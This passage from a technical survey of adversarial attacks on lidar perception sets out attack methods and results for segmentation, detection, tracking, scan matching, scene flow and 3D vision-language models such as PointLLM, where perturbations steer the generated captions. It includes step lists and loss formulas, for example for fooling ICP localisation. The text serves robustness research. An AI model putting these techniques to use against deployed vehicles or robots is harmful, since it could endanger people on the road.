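| Square Attack, black-box | 0.3 | 19.5 |

Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and uses the network's predictions to decide which changes to keep. With 1,000 queries, it did far more damage than PGD with the same limit or even a larger one. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well, so the PGD results are not the worst case. Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk, but their black-box result contradicts this.

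PGD's step size is one likely cause. Each of its 40 steps is one fortieth of the limit, so a pixel can reach the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. The loss may also put too much weight on pixels that are already misclassified. In a separate comparison, PGD lowered the mIoU of LENet, CENet and FIDNet by about 17 points each. This is weak evidence about which design is safest, because the same badly tuned attack could underestimate the damage to all three.

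Bouras and colleagues take a different approach and generate a new scan instead of altering an existing one. They use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic range image over many small steps. It also receives a label map that specifies where the road, cars and buildings should be. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the first half of the 50 steps normally, so that the general layout of the scene takes shape.
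2. At each later step, convert the model's internal representation into a range image and run a segmentation network on it.
3. Compute the gradient of the average cross-entropy and shift the internal representation by a fixed distance s in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Convert the final representation into the adversarial range image.

Running the model again from the same noise without step 3 gives a clean image for comparison. Bouras and colleagues took the gradients from CENet and tested whether the attack transferred to RangeNet++, another segmentation network. The table gives the drop in mIoU as a percentage of its value on the clean generated images. The last column compares the features of generated and real scans, and a lower score means more realistic images.

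| Attack | Drop on CENet | Drop on RangeNet++ | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, s = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, limit 0.016 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 109.8 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

SegPGD with a limit of 0.016 does more damage to both networks than any diffusion setting in the table, and its images score as slightly more realistic than those from the diffusion attack with s = 6. One-step FGSM also beats s = 6 on both networks at about the same realism. Bouras and colleagues emphasise that s = 6 transfers much better than SegPGD, but that comparison uses SegPGD with a limit of 0.004. The diffusion attack produces smoother images than the strongest versions of its rivals, which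 show visible noise, but those versions have a much larger limit of 0.120.

The percentage drops are also relative to very low scores. On clean generated images, CENet had an mIoU of only 9.19 and RangeNet++ 18.91, so a 46.8% drop on CENet is a loss of about 4 points. The effect is clearer in common classes. With s = 6, CENet's IoU fell from 42.1 to 5.8 for cars and from 65.7 to 48.2 for roads.

Some of these errors may come from wrong labels rather than from the network. The experiment treats the label map as correct, but the attack changes the scene while the diffusion model is still generating it, so a region labelled as a car could stop looking like one. The realism score compares whole collections of images, so it can't show whether each pixel still fits its label.

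### Detection: scores and overlap

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, direction, label and score. The score is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object of that kind. A box usually counts as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover.

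Suppose a car's true box is 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the detector places a box of the same size 1 m too far forward. The two boxes overlap by 9 m³ and together cover 15 m³, so the IoU is 0.6. At 2 m the IoU falls to 0.33, and from 4 m onwards it stays at zero. Average precision combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

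An attacker can make a detector mislabel an object, shift its box or miss it. To make the detector miss an object, the attacker must lower the score of every candidate box around it, since the detector may otherwise output the next best one.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAttack*, used a detector's scores without its gradients. Their attack adds a few points beside the object:

1. Create 20 random sets of points and simulate how a lidar would scan an object with each shape.
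2. Run the detector on each result. While it still recognises the object, give the set a fitness of 1 − S, where S is the score.
3. Once the attack works, also reward points that lie close to the object and to each other. If the detector has given the object a wrong label, reward a high score for that label.
4. Combine and randomly alter the fittest sets, as in a genetic algorithm. Then try small random changes, sometimes accepting a worse result to avoid getting stuck.
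5. Repeat for up to 1,000 generations.

If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the fitness rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The search therefore still minimises confidence in the right answer or maximises it in a wrong one, but it does so by trial and error.

The table shows success rates for cars in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. "Easy" cars are fully visible and "hard" ones are partly hidden. PointRCNN works on points, PointPillars on vertical columns of space, and PV-RCNN++ on both points and voxels.

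| Detector | 5 points, easy | 5 points, hard | 10 points, easy | 10 points, hard | 40 points, easy | 40 points, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 70% | 89% | 83% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| PointPillars | 44% | 78% | 82% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| PV-RCNN++ | 23% | 58% | 55% | 89% | 80% | 96% |

Hard cars have fewer lidar points, so adding a few has more effect. The attack worked best from the angle it was built for, and its success rate fell sharply once the object turned more than about 10°. Adversarial training helped but didn't stop the attack. PointRCNN still misidentified 15% to 31% of objects under attack, depending on their difficulty, compared with 4% to 13% without an attack.

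LiDAR-SHIELD now includes an attack based on LiDAttack. Gkillas and colleagues ran it on SECOND, a detector that uses sparse 3D convolutions, adding 20 points to each target. The mAP fell from 70.43 to 52.51. This effect looks much smaller than the success rates in the table, but mAP measures something different. The search was also limited to 1,000 queries per target, while the original LiDAttack could evaluate up to 20,000 sets of points, not counting the extra random changes.

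They also ran white-box attacks that maximise the detector's loss. The table shows how much of its original mAP each detector kept on KITTI.

| Attack | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Move each point by up to 5 cm | 90.9% | 33.0% |
| Move each point by up to 10 cm | 65.5% | 10.6% |
| Remove 1.5% of the points | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| Add 300 points, limit 0.5 m | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Add 300 points, limit 0.7 m | 71.1% | 76.8% |

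Gkillas and colleagues infer that voxel detectors such as SECOND are less sensitive to small movements. That may be true, but Tao and colleagues showed that ordinary gradients can make a sparse network look more robust than it is. An attack that accounts for voxels switching on and off would show how much of SECOND's advantage is real.

In the last two rows, both detectors did slightly better under the 0.7 m limit than under the 0.5 m limit, which is another sign of a weak search. Any change allowed under 0.5 m is also allowed under 0.7 m, so the larger limit cannot make the best possible attack less effective.

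### Tracking: replacing the overlap

A tracker starts with a box around an object in the first scan and predicts a new box in each later one. An attack succeeds if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes falls below a threshold. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR Point Cloud Tracking Against Adversarial Attack*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2024) considered the gradient of this overlap hard to compute, so they used losses suited to each tracker's design instead.

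P2B and BAT propose many candidate boxes and choose the one with the highest confidence $s_i$. The attack raises the confidence of boxes whose centres are far from the true one and lowers it for boxes nearby:

$$\mathcal{H}=-\sum_{i\,\text{far}}\log s_i-\sum_{i\,\text{near}}\log(1-s_i)$$

STNet produces a map of the object's likely positions, and the attack tries to move the map's peak to the opposite side. M2Track predicts how far the object has moved since the previous scan. The attack on M2Track minimises the difference between this prediction and a false movement, so its loss contains no confidence score. The false movement is the true one plus the object's width, length and height, because a box shifted by its own size along every axis no longer overlaps the true box.

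The table shows results for cars in KITTI. The success score summarises how often the overlap between the predicted and true boxes meets a threshold, over a range of thresholds.

| Tracker | No attack | Random noise | PGD | Transfer from P2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2B | 56.82 | 51.51 | 20.35 | not applicable |
| BAT | 63.29 | 58.71 | 43.06 | 53.33 |
| STNet | 67.33 | 65.23 | 21.36 | 61.50 |
| M2Track | 67.54 | 65.96 | 6.56 | 53.60 |

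The transfer attack changes only the points inside the predicted box. Like PF-Attack, it randomly splits the change in two and optimises each part to work on its own. It did more damage than random noise on all three other trackers, but far less than PGD. Another attack in the same tests, which trains a generator in advance, transferred better but distorted the point clouds more.

Tian and colleagues conclude that M2Track's design is the most vulnerable for cars, but the difference could also come from the loss used to attack it. M2Track's attack loss directly specifies a wrong position, whereas the other losses work through confidence scores or a map. On nuScenes, a sparser driving dataset, PGD reduced STNet's score for cars only from 40.56 to 38.87, and random noise reduced it to 39.14. Tian and colleagues attribute the greater robustness on nuScenes to training on sparse scans, but an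 attack that barely beats random noise may have failed to find an effective change. LiDAR-SHIELD's 2026 tests don't resolve this because they cover segmentation and detection but not tracking.

### Models that describe objects in words

In a 3D vision-language model, an encoder converts the point cloud into features, a second component translates them into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes a description one word at a time. Each word is a choice among thousands of labels, so captioning is a long series of classifications.

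Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked two such models, PointLLM and GPT4Point, with full access to their weights. Their caption attack extends cross-entropy to a sentence. For a target caption with words $c_1,\dots,c_m$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}=-\sum_{l=1}^{m}\log p(c_l\mid c_1,\dots,c_{l-1},S')$$

If the three words of a target phrase have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90%, the whole phrase has a probability of 4.5%, and the attack pushes hardest on the 10% word. Each probability assumes that the model has already written the earlier target words. In use, the model continues from its own words, so one different early word can lead to a different caption. The untargeted version lowers the probability of the correct caption, but the model may still describe the object correctly in other words.

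The vision attack ignores the words. It compares the features F that reach the language model, using the cosine similarity

$$\cos(S,S')=\frac{F(S)\cdot F(S')}{\lVert F(S)\rVert\,\lVert F(S')\rVert}$$

The untargeted version makes the altered cloud's features less similar to those of the original, while the targeted version makes them more similar to those of another object. Attacks on networks that output shapes also use this kind of feature matching. The untargeted search has to start from a small random change because the similarity is at its maximum of 1 at the original cloud, where the slope is zero.

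Both attacks penalise visible distortion with terms adapted from HiT-ADV, which hides changes in complex parts of the surface. Liu and Cheung scored the captions by asking GPT-4 to compare each one with a reference and award up to 100 points for matching details. An untargeted attack should lower the score against the correct caption, while a targeted attack should raise it against the target caption.

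| Model and attack | Match with correct caption, untargeted | Hausdorff distance | Match with target caption, targeted | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, no attack | 46.6 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| PointLLM, vision | 26.4 | 0.083 | 7.1 | 0.163 |
| PointLLM, caption | 31.8 | 0.146 | 9.6 | 0.361 |
| GPT4Point, no attack | 48.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| GPT4Point, vision | 9.9 | 0.060 | 17.5 | 0.127 |
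| GPT4Point, caption | 11.2 | 0.088 | 27.7 | 0.216 |

For untargeted attacks, changing the features worked better than changing the words and distorted the clouds less. The caption attack came closer to a chosen caption but needed more distortion. Even then, PointLLM's captions matched few of the target's details.

The gap is just as clear when the models only have to name the object. Untargeted attacks succeeded between 69.7% and 93.7% of the time, and targeted ones between 12.1% and 20.8%. Standard defences offered little protection. DUP-Net, for example, reduced the success of the untargeted vision attack on PointLLM from 85.4% to 80.5% on ModelNet40. Some of the remaining errors could come from the defence itself, because it also changes the cloud.

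Liu and Cheung attribute the weak targeted results to the encoder. They argue that it maps point clouds to features irregularly, so small movements of the points can't steer the features towards a chosen meaning. To test this, they removed all limits on distortion and ran the targeted caption attack twice, once by moving points and once by changing the encoder's output directly.

| Model and dataset | Moving points | Changing features |
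|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, ModelNet40 | 16.0% | 48.9% |
| PointLLM, Objaverse | 20.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT4Point, ModelNet40 | 20.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT4Point, Objaverse | 23.9% | 84.5% |

This is good evidence that the language model isn't the main obstacle, since it often produces the target once it receives suitable features. It is weaker evidence that the encoder is irregular, because an attacker who changes the features directly can give them values that no point cloud would produce, and would have an advantage even if the encoder were perfectly smooth.

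The success rates for moving points, between 16% and 24%, also can't be the true limit. With no restriction on distortion, an attacker could move every point to match a cloud that the model already describes as the target. Ignoring any effect of the points' colours, this would nearly always work, so the gradient search must be missing solutions. An irregular encoder could cause this, but so could too few steps or a poor initialisation. The encoder, Point-BERT, also groups neighbouring points into patches before computing features, and the choice of patches has no useful gradient, much like the choice of occupied voxels in a sparse network.

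Another experiment by Liu and Cheung supports their explanation more. When they restricted which parts of the surface could change, targeted success was 15.6% to 21.7%, close to the unrestricted rates. When they also required neighbouring points to move together, it fell to between 8.2% and 14.9%. The search therefore seems to depend on rough, uncoordinated movements, as we would expect if the encoder is irregular.

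They also contrast their results with targeted attacks on image models, which often succeed, but they take the image results from earlier research and didn't run both kinds of attack under the same conditions. Point clouds don't in themselves prevent targeted attacks, since Xiang and colleagues reached every target label on PointNet. A better test would start from a cloud of the target object and gradually move its points towards the original cloud, making sure at every step that the model still outputs the target description. If even that left a large distortion, the models would be harder to steer than PointNet, and a weak search wouldn't fully explain the low success rates.

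## What replaces label confidence when the output is a shape or a position?

A completion network takes a partial scan, such as the front of a chair, and returns a point cloud of the whole object. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *PointCA* that this output has no class scores, so an attacker has no cross-entropy to minimise. Programs that return a vehicle's position, or the motion of every point between two scans, don't output labels either, so an attacker can't maximise confidence in a wrong one.

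The objection rules out only the adversarial loss in the usual method. An attacker can replace that loss with one that suits the new output, and keep the gradient search and the limit on distortion.

An attacker could also keep using confidence by feeding the returned shape to a classifier, much as AdvPC does. But this makes the classifier's label the goal, and a label can change even when the shape barely changes. To turn a chair into a sofa, the attacker needs a loss that compares shapes.

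### Making an autoencoder rebuild another shape

An autoencoder has two parts, an encoder that compresses a cloud into a code and a decoder that rebuilds it. Lang, Kotlicki and Avidan (2020), in *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds*, looked for small changes to a cloud S that make the network rebuild a different object T. They compared two adversarial losses:

$$f_{\text{code}}=\lVert E(S')-E(T)\rVert,\qquad f_{\text{shape}}=D_C\big(G(S'),T\big)$$

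E is the encoder, G is the whole autoencoder and $D_C$ is the two-way Chamfer distance. Both attacks also penalise the Chamfer distance between S′ and S. Matching the shape requires the gradients of both the encoder and the decoder, while matching the code requires only the encoder's, which helps if the decoder runs on a server the attacker can't inspect.

Errors of the same size in the code can change the shape by different amounts. Suppose the code has two numbers, and the decoder multiplies the first by 10 to get the object's height and uses the second as its width. An error of 0.01 in the first number changes the height by 0.1, but the same error in the second changes the width by only 0.01. The two errors give the same code loss but different shape losses.

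Lang and colleagues took 25 clouds from each of 13 classes and tried to turn each cloud into an object from each of the other 12, which gave 3,900 source-target pairs. Each cloud had 2,048 points and fitted inside a unit cube. The last column of the table is the output's distance from the target divided by the network's error when its input is the target itself.

| Attack | Points more than 0.05 from the original | Chamfer, altered to original | Chamfer, output to target | Relative to normal error |
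|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the code | 25 | 0.00053 | 0.00140 | 2.16 |
| Matching the shape | 24 | 0.00044 | 0.00063 | 1.11 |

The shape attack's error is only 11% above normal. Its output is about 15 times further from the source than from the target, so the network does return a different object. The code attack's output is about five times further from the source. Both attacks leave about 1% of the points visibly off the surface.

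These results depend on choosing easy targets. For each source object and target class, Lang and colleagues tried the five objects in that class closest to the source in Chamfer distance and kept the one with the lowest sum of input distortion and output error. An autoencoder's output follows the geometry of its input, so a target with a similar outline requires less movement. When they chose targets at random, the shape attack's relative error rose from 1.11 to 2.01 and the number of stray points from 24 to 36. An attacker who can accept any object in the target class will therefore do much better than one who needs a particular object.

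The closest target can also be an unusual member of its class. One airplane target had no wings, and a PointNet classifier labelled it a watercraft. Even without an attack, PointNet recognised only 64.6% of the rebuilt targets. It gave the target label to 55.3% of the shape attack's outputs and 45.8% of the code attack's. When Lang and colleagues allowed only targets that PointNet recognised, the shape attack's rate rose to 76.0%, and the relative error rose slightly to 1.14.

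The relative error can be misleading too. In a test with only the nearest object as a target, it improved from 1.11 to 1.06, even though the output's distance from the target rose from 0.00063 to 0.00080. The network was worse at rebuilding those targets, which made the attack look better by comparison.

Attacks made for classifiers don't work on autoencoders. Lang and colleagues ran Xiang and colleagues' point-moving attack on PointNet, and it reached the target label every time. After an autoencoder rebuilt the clouds, PointNet gave only 1% of them the target label, and the rebuilt shapes were nearly the same as without an attack. Part of this drop is probably because that attack's wrong labels are fragile. AdvPC would be a fairer example of a label-based attack because it takes reconstruction into account.

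Neither of the new attacks transferred well. On an autoencoder of the same design with different initial weights, the relative error was 5.70 for the code attack and 7.51 for the shape attack. On FoldingNet, which builds a shape by folding a flat sheet, the errors were 12.88 and 17.39. The outputs were often hybrids of the source and the target. The shape attack is more accurate than the code attack on the network it was built on but less accurate on others, probably because it also fits details specific to that network's decoder.

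Removing stray points undid much of the damage. The distance between the shape attack's output and the source fell from 24.7 to 3.1 times the normal error, and the share of outputs with the right label rose from 11.4% to 79.5%. Some traces of the attack remained, such as a table whose top resembled a sofa's seat. However, neither attack was adaptive, meaning designed to get around this defence.

### Completing a partial scan as the wrong object

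A completion network is less constrained than an autoencoder because it has to generate the part of the object that the sensor missed. Hu and colleagues attacked four such networks with ModelNet10 objects, each seen from one side as a cloud of 1,024 points. Their geometry loss is the Chamfer distance between the completed shape and the target's full shape. Their latent loss needs only a partial scan of the target and compares the encoder's features for that scan with those for the attacked scan. It adds the L2 distance between the two sets of features to a measure of how much they differ as probability distributions.

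Partial scans have dense patches and sparse ones, so a movement that goes unnoticed in a sparse patch may create an obvious outlier in a dense one. PointCA therefore sets a separate limit for each point:

$$\varepsilon_i=\eta\,(d_i+3\sigma_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the average distance from point i to its eight nearest neighbours, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those distances, and η scales all the limits. As a simplified example, suppose each point has only two neighbours. A point in a dense patch has both neighbours 0.02 away, so d = 0.02 and σ = 0. A point near an edge has neighbours 0.03 and 0.05 away, so d = 0.04 and σ = 0.014. With η = 1.5, the limits are 0.03 for the dense point and 0.12 for the edge point. If a gradient step moves both points by 0.1, the attack pulls the dense point back to 0.03 from its original position and leaves the edge point where the step put it.

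Hu and colleagues found that these limits gave better attacks with fewer outliers than a single limit for all points, at the same overall distortion. The case for including σ is weaker. On the network PCN, leaving out σ and doubling η from 2.5 to 5 gave a relative error of 1.53, compared with 1.52 for the full formula at η = 2.5, with nearly the same number of outliers. So σ seems to help mainly by loosening the limits.

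The next table shows the relative error for η = 5, averaged over 9,000 source-target pairs. The classifier attack is again the one from Xiang and colleagues, this time using a PointNet++ trained to label partial scans.

| Network | Random noise | Classifier attack | Geometry loss | Latent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 4.39 | 4.54 | 1.36 | 1.74 |
| RFA | 4.88 | 5.15 | 1.74 | 2.65 |
| GRNet | 4.62 | 4.89 | 1.64 | 3.96 |
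| VRCNet | 4.79 | 5.07 | 1.92 | 1.94 |

Random noise barely moves the output towards the target, so its column shows roughly what an ineffective attack would score. By that standard, the classifier attack is ineffective, and the latent loss achieves little on GRNet. The geometry loss works on all four networks.

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues report a fall in performance from 77.9% to 16.7%. These figures are the accuracy of a separate PointNet++ classifier on shapes completed by PCN, so they measure whether a completed shape is still recognisable as its original class. The classifier gave the target label to only 43% of the attacked shapes. Many of the rest had become a different object or a shape the classifier didn't recognise.

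Attacks sometimes rank differently by the output's distance from the target shape than by how often a classifier gives it the target label. On VRCNet, the latent loss and the geometry loss brought the output about equally close to the target, but PointNet++ gave the target label to 50.7% of the shapes from the latent loss and only 27.8% of those from the geometry loss. On PCN, the latent loss left the output farther from the target but produced the target label slightly more often. An attacker who wants to fool a later classifier may therefore prefer a loss that gives a less accurate shape.

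Hu and colleagues also tested outlier removal with DUP-Net's settings. The table gives the average distance between the completed and true shapes for the geometry loss with η = 5.

| Network | Clean scan | Clean scan, filtered | Attacked scan | Attacked scan, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| RFA | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| GRNet | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
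| VRCNet | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.025 |

The filter removed more than 80% of the added error on PCN but only about a tenth on GRNet. It also made clean completions slightly worse, because points at the edge of a partial scan can look like outliers. Hu and colleagues attribute the filter's poor results to the uneven spacing of partial scans, but this can't be the whole explanation, since all four networks received the same kind of scan and the filter worked well on PCN.

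### Giving a vehicle the wrong position

A robot or self-driving car can estimate its position by lining up a new lidar scan with an earlier scan or a map. The standard method, Iterative Closest Point (ICP), isn't a neural network and has neither labels nor learned weights. It works as follows:

1. Guess how the vehicle has moved. Without other sensors, the guess may be that it hasn't moved.
2. Shift and rotate the new scan by that amount.
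3. Pair the points of the two scans by finding nearest neighbours.
4. Adjust the movement to reduce the average squared distance between the pairs.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the distance no longer falls.

Suppose a robot in a corridor measures the end wall at 5 m, drives 0.4 m forward and measures it at 4.6 m. ICP aligns the new scan with the old one by shifting it 0.4 m forward, which is the distance the robot drove. If an attacker changes the second reading to 4.8 m, the best fit is a shift of 0.2 m.

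Yoshida, Hojo and Fujino (2022), in *Adversarial Scan Attack against Scan Matching Algorithm for Pose Estimation*, turned this into a gradient attack. The attacker chooses a false movement, with rotation $R_{\text{adv}}$ and translation $t_{\text{adv}}$, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(S_{\text{ref}},\;R_{\text{adv}}(S+\delta)+t_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

where L is the quantity that ICP itself minimises. ICP keeps the scan fixed and searches for a movement that fits it. The attack keeps the false movement fixed and searches for changes δ to the scan that make it fit. In the corridor example, the false movement of 0.2 m puts the wall at 4.8 m, which leaves a gap of 0.2 m until the attack lengthens the reading by that amount.

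In a simulated corridor, the robot drove 4.61 m while the attacker tried to halve every estimated movement. The attacker could change the distances in each scan within 50° of straight ahead. ICP estimated a total of 2.33 m, and NDT, a related method that represents the reference scan as a set of normal distributions, estimated 2.34 m. Both are close to the attacker's goal of 2.3 m.

The attack was less precise when it could change only one side of the scan. For one pair of scans, the attacker wanted ICP to estimate a movement of 0.19 m, but the best fit was at 0.24 m. The loss rewards a good fit at the false movement even if another movement fits better. It resembles a classifier loss that raises the target's logit without accounting for the other logits. Subtracting the loss at competing movements, as a margin loss does with competing labels, might bring the best fit closer to the target.

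Yoshida and colleagues also tried starting ICP from the true movement, which accurate wheel sensors might supply. This didn't protect ICP, because the changed scan shifts the best fit, and ICP finds that shifted fit from either starting point. But NDT resisted the attack when the attacker controlled fewer points. These tests use other sensors only for the initial guess. A system that also compared its final estimate with the wheel sensors could detect a mismatch.

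*SLAMSpoof* (2025) criticises this work for covering only 2D lidar and not explaining how an attacker would alter the readings. Yoshida and colleagues do discuss where to place laser devices, but all their experiments are simulations in which the attacker knows the next scan in advance.

### Maximising the position error

Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024), in *Prepared for the Worst*, ask a different question at the University of Toronto: how wrong can ICP become if each point moves by no more than a given distance? Their attack has no target position. It trains a generator, modelled on LG-GAN, to change a scan in a single pass. The generator minimises

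$$\mathcal{L}=-\lVert w_\rho\odot\rho\rVert-\lVert w_\phi\odot\phi\rVert+\frac{10}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(\lVert x_i-x'_i\rVert-\varepsilon,\,0\big)^2$$

The error in ICP's estimate consists of a translation ρ and a rotation φ. The weights w determine which parts of the error count, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The last term penalises points that move further than ε. With ε = 1 m, a movement of 0.9 m adds no penalty, and a movement of 1.2 m adds 0.04 to the average, before the factor of 10 is applied. Training uses a version of ICP that gradients can pass through.

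Zhang, Laconte and colleagues tested the generator on about 32 km of driving and counted only horizontal position errors. They compared it with two simple attacks, one that shifts the whole scan in a random horizontal direction and one that moves each point at right angles to the surface it lies on.

| Limit ε | No attack | Shift whole scan | Move along normals | Generator | Generator beats normals |
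|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.07 m | 1.16 m | 1.31 m | 1.86 m | 98.2% |
| 3 m | 0.07 m | 3.14 m | 3.57 m | 4.47 m | 94.6% |
| 5 m | 0.07 m | 5.07 m | 5.21 m | 6.48 m | 88.3% |

The claim that the attack beats the baselines more than 88% of the time comes from the last row, its weakest comparison. That figure is the share of scans on which the generator causes a larger error than the baseline, and it doesn't measure how often ICP fails badly enough to matter.

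Shifting the whole scan gives a baseline. If every point moves 1 m, even a perfect algorithm will get the position wrong by 1 m, because the lidar would record the same scan from 1 m away. (The table shows 1.16 m because the simple attacks were given a slightly higher limit to make up for the generator's soft limit.) Only the error beyond this baseline shows how much an attack exploits ICP. For the generator, that extra error is about 0.7 m at the 1 m limit and 1.4 m at the 5 m limit.

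The error in the estimated position can exceed the distance that any point moves. Suppose two walls meet at a right angle, and an attacker moves each wall 1 m outwards. No point has moved more than 1 m, but the corner has moved 1.41 m diagonally, so ICP will misjudge the position by 1.41 m if it fits the scan to the walls.

The largest error the search finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible error, though Zhang, Laconte and colleagues present it as an estimate of the worst. An earlier analytical method found larger errors in some places, mostly on roads beside buildings, while the generator found larger ones in less structured surroundings. The researchers also left out scans on which ICP didn't converge, which may include the most serious failures. The attack is still useful for comparing places. With a limit of 1 m, most locations had errors below 2.2 m, while some near car parks,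 where there are few landmarks, had errors of 3 to 5 m.

The Toronto attack corresponds to an untargeted attack on a classifier, and the attack by Yoshida and colleagues corresponds to a targeted one. A large error in an arbitrary direction may be easy to notice, while a smaller error in a chosen direction could lead a robot where the attacker wants it.

### Hiding the most trusted matches

Neural networks can also line up scans. They describe small regions of each scan with features, match similar regions and use the matches to estimate the movement. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, write the last step as

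$$\min_{R,t}\;\sum_i w_i\,\lVert Rp_i+t-q_i\rVert^2$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are matched points and $w_i$ is the confidence in the match. Confidence is back, but it now belongs to a pair of points instead of a label. If there is no rotation, the best translation is the weighted average of the shifts that the matches suggest. Suppose one match suggests 1.0 m with weight 0.9 and another suggests 1.4 m with weight 0.1. The estimate is 1.04 m, but it jumps to 1.4 m if the attacker hides the first match.

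Lao and colleagues' attack runs a copy of the network, ranks the matched points by confidence and removes the regions around the highest-ranked ones. It needs no gradient search and resembles attacks that delete a classifier's most influential points. In tests on KITTI, removing these regions significantly reduced the accuracy of the networks HRegNet, D3Feat and GeoTransformer.

How well this works should depend on how many good matches are left. In HRegNet, few of the 256 first-stage matches have high confidence, and later stages build on the estimate made from them. D3Feat's most trusted points often lie close together, so hiding a few regions removes many of them. GeoTransformer chooses the movement that fits the most matches, so the attack has to remove the regions those matches come from.

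### Misjudging motion between two scans

A scene flow network receives two consecutive scans and predicts how far each point in the first has moved. The usual measure of error is the end-point error (EPE), the average distance between the predicted and true movements:

$$\text{EPE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert F_{\text{pred}}(p_i)-F_{\text{true}}(p_i)\rVert$$

Oskouie, Moin and Kasaei (2024), in *Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds*, put EPE in place of cross-entropy and otherwise used FGSM and PGD unchanged. They altered the first scan to maximise the error. These are the results on KITTI:

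| Network | No attack | Random noise | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOT | 0.110 | 2.377 | 3.159 | 3.821 |
| FlowNet3D | 0.299 | 2.378 | 2.932 | 3.141 |
| HPLFlowNet | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.196 | 0.203 |

In their abstract, Oskouie and colleagues highlight the largest relative increase, 33.7, for FLOT under the ten-step attack. Random noise alone accounts for more than half of that increase, although they write that random changes had no noticeable effect. In this table, that is true only of HPLFlowNet.

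*FlowCraft* (Mahima, Perera and colleagues, 2025) identifies a deeper problem, which is that the measure can count a correct prediction as an error. Suppose a point moves from 0 to 1, a movement of 1. If an attacker shifts its starting position to −0.5, the correct movement becomes 1.5. A network that predicts 1.5 is right about the scans it received, but the measure compares its prediction with the original movement and gives it an error of 0.5.

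This could explain most of the damage in the table. The one-step attack moves each coordinate by 2, so each point moves 3.46. A network that followed the altered points perfectly would have an error of 3.46 against the original motion, which is more than either FLOT or FlowNet3D had after one step. When the attack moved the points along only one axis, that error would be 2, and the two networks' errors were between 1.4 and 1.9. Only FLOT's ten-step error clearly exceeds what the moved points could explain. Strangely, HPLFlowNet's predictions hardly changed, although the points had supposedly moved so far. The altered coordinates may not have reached every part of that network.

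Mahima and colleagues solve this by altering the second scan, so that the points whose motion the network predicts stay where they are. Their attack, FlowCraft, moves only points on vehicles and people. It maximises EPE while penalising the Chamfer distance from the original scan, but sets no fixed limit on that distance. On the network DeFlow, FlowCraft raised the error on these objects by 2.91 times its original value, compared with 2.16 times for PGD. It also caused about twice as much error per unit of Chamfer distance as PGD did.

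However, altering the second scan doesn't remove the problem. If the attacker moves the point's final position from 1 to 1.5, the scans again show a movement of 1.5, and a network that reports 1.5 still gets an error of 0.5. As with ICP, a better test would subtract the error that a perfect method would make on the altered scans.

FlowCraft's clouds also affected other networks, but they did much less damage than PGD's to two methods that fit the motion from scratch for every pair of scans. On Argoverse 2, a driving dataset, FlowCraft raised the error of one of these methods, NSFP, by 72%, while PGD raised it by 258%. NSFP searches for a motion that makes the Chamfer distance between the two scans small. FlowCraft keeps this distance small between the original and altered scans, so it has little effect on NSFP's search.

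### Different meanings of success

A classifier either gives the target label or doesn't, so an attack's success rate needs no further definition. Shapes and positions can be slightly or very wrong, and different attacks use different measures of this error.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Ideal result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues, shape loss | A chosen object | Relative error of 1 or less | 1.11 |
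| Hu and colleagues, geometry loss on PCN | A chosen object | Relative error of 1 or less | 1.36 |
| Yoshida and colleagues, ICP | A chosen movement | 2.3 m | 2.33 m |
| Zhang, Laconte and colleagues, 1 m limit | The largest position error | No upper limit | 1.86 m |
| Mahima and colleagues, DeFlow | The largest motion error | No upper limit | Rise of 2.91 times |

Even the first two rows measure different things. Lang and colleagues square the distances and Hu and colleagues don't. If every distance were 36% longer than normal, the relative error would be 1.36 without squaring and about 1.8 with it. Lang and colleagues also report the best of five targets for each pair of source and target class, while Hu and colleagues average over all five.

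Computing a success rate from such numbers requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine the result. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if its relative error falls below a chosen value. On PCN, nearly 30% of their geometry attacks succeed at a threshold of 1, and most succeed at 2. For position errors, the threshold should come from the task. An error of 1.86 m could put a car in the wrong lane but might make little difference to a robot crossing an empty field.

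## Do the attacks work on real objects and sensors?

Most of the attacks so far change coordinates in a file. To fool a classifier with a real object, an attacker has to make the object. A sensor then measures it, so the classifier receives the sensor's points instead of the attacker's.

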